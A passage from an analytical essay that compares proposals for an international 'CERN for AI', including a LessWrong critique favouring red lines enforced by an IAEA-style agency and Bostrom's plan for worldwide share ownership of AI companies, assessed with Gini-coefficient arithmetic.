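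Supporters of a "CERN for AI" do not agree on what it would be. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, lists some of the choices, including whether the project would replace existing developers or work alongside them. He doubts whether the term is worth keeping. The versions fall on different steps:

- Chatham House, the London think tank, describes a coalition for research into safer AI, which could stay at step 2.
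- Petropoulos and colleagues want a European laboratory that builds AI systems people can trust. It would work at step 3 and license its models to companies, which is close to step 4.
- Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility for all frontier training, at steps 3 and 4, with a separate international agency to supervise it.
- Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called the EU's gigafactory partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 200m AI investment plan at Paris action summit*. That version provides the machines, and scientists and companies train the models.

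Only the first of these clearly resembles a safety institute. Two of the others are new organizations for building models, and people who want a new one have little reason to care whether an existing testing organization can start building models, except as a quicker way to begin.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, is the bluntest criticism of these plans. Its author helped draft a public appeal for international limits on AI. The essay considers three versions of the idea. It argues that a merger of the leading companies during a pause in development would improve safety but is unlikely, partly because the companies' leaders would not work together. A new laboratory that tries to catch up with these companies is politically realistic, but would probably stay two or three generations behind. A research centre would lack the power to change anyone's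 behaviour.

The proposal is for governments to agree first on "red lines", things no developer may do, and then to create an agency like the IAEA to check compliance. It rests on the assumption that weak enforcement now harms safety more than a shortage of research does. Someone who thinks researchers don't yet know how to control very capable AI could accept the need for red lines and still want a laboratory.

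The essay's historical example also fits its argument imperfectly. The IAEA was already applying safeguards before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, though the essay presents the two as an example of agreeing on limits first and building the institution later. States could sign the treaty partly because an inspector was available, which is a better argument for founding a testing institute early than for waiting.

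The critic's proposed agency would be at step 1, with inspection powers, and the closed charter would suit it well. But the critic would support a joint builder if a credible pause and merger were on offer, and an institute with a permanent ban couldn't take part. So even this critic might want an amendment rule that ten willing governments could use.

Bostrom would leave building AI to companies and let people, pension funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. In one version, a single American company would lead, any one foreign country could own up to perhaps 20% of it, and the US government would promise not to nationalise it. Foreign investors would have some say in the company and a reason to want it to succeed. He argues that this is close to the present arrangement, needs no huge public budget and could begin immediately, whereas an international laboratory would be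 slow to set up and, with staff from many countries, would have difficulty keeping its work secret.

He mostly compares his plan with an American government monopoly, which makes the plan look fairer than a comparison with a joint institute would. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and about 0.96 for an American monopoly, even if all Americans benefited equally. If a fraction *f* of people share everything equally and the rest get nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *f*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, which gives 0.958. By the same formula, a project whose ten member states had a tenth of the world's people would score 0.90, about the same as share ownership.

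Bostrom thinks his plan could work alongside international bodies that set standards, monitor developers or enforce rules, but he is more doubtful about bodies that would own or run AI projects. A safety institute that fitted his plan would stay at step 1, though he doesn't design one himself. The companies' investors would have good reason to prefer the closed charter, since the open one would let ten governments use public money to compete with them.
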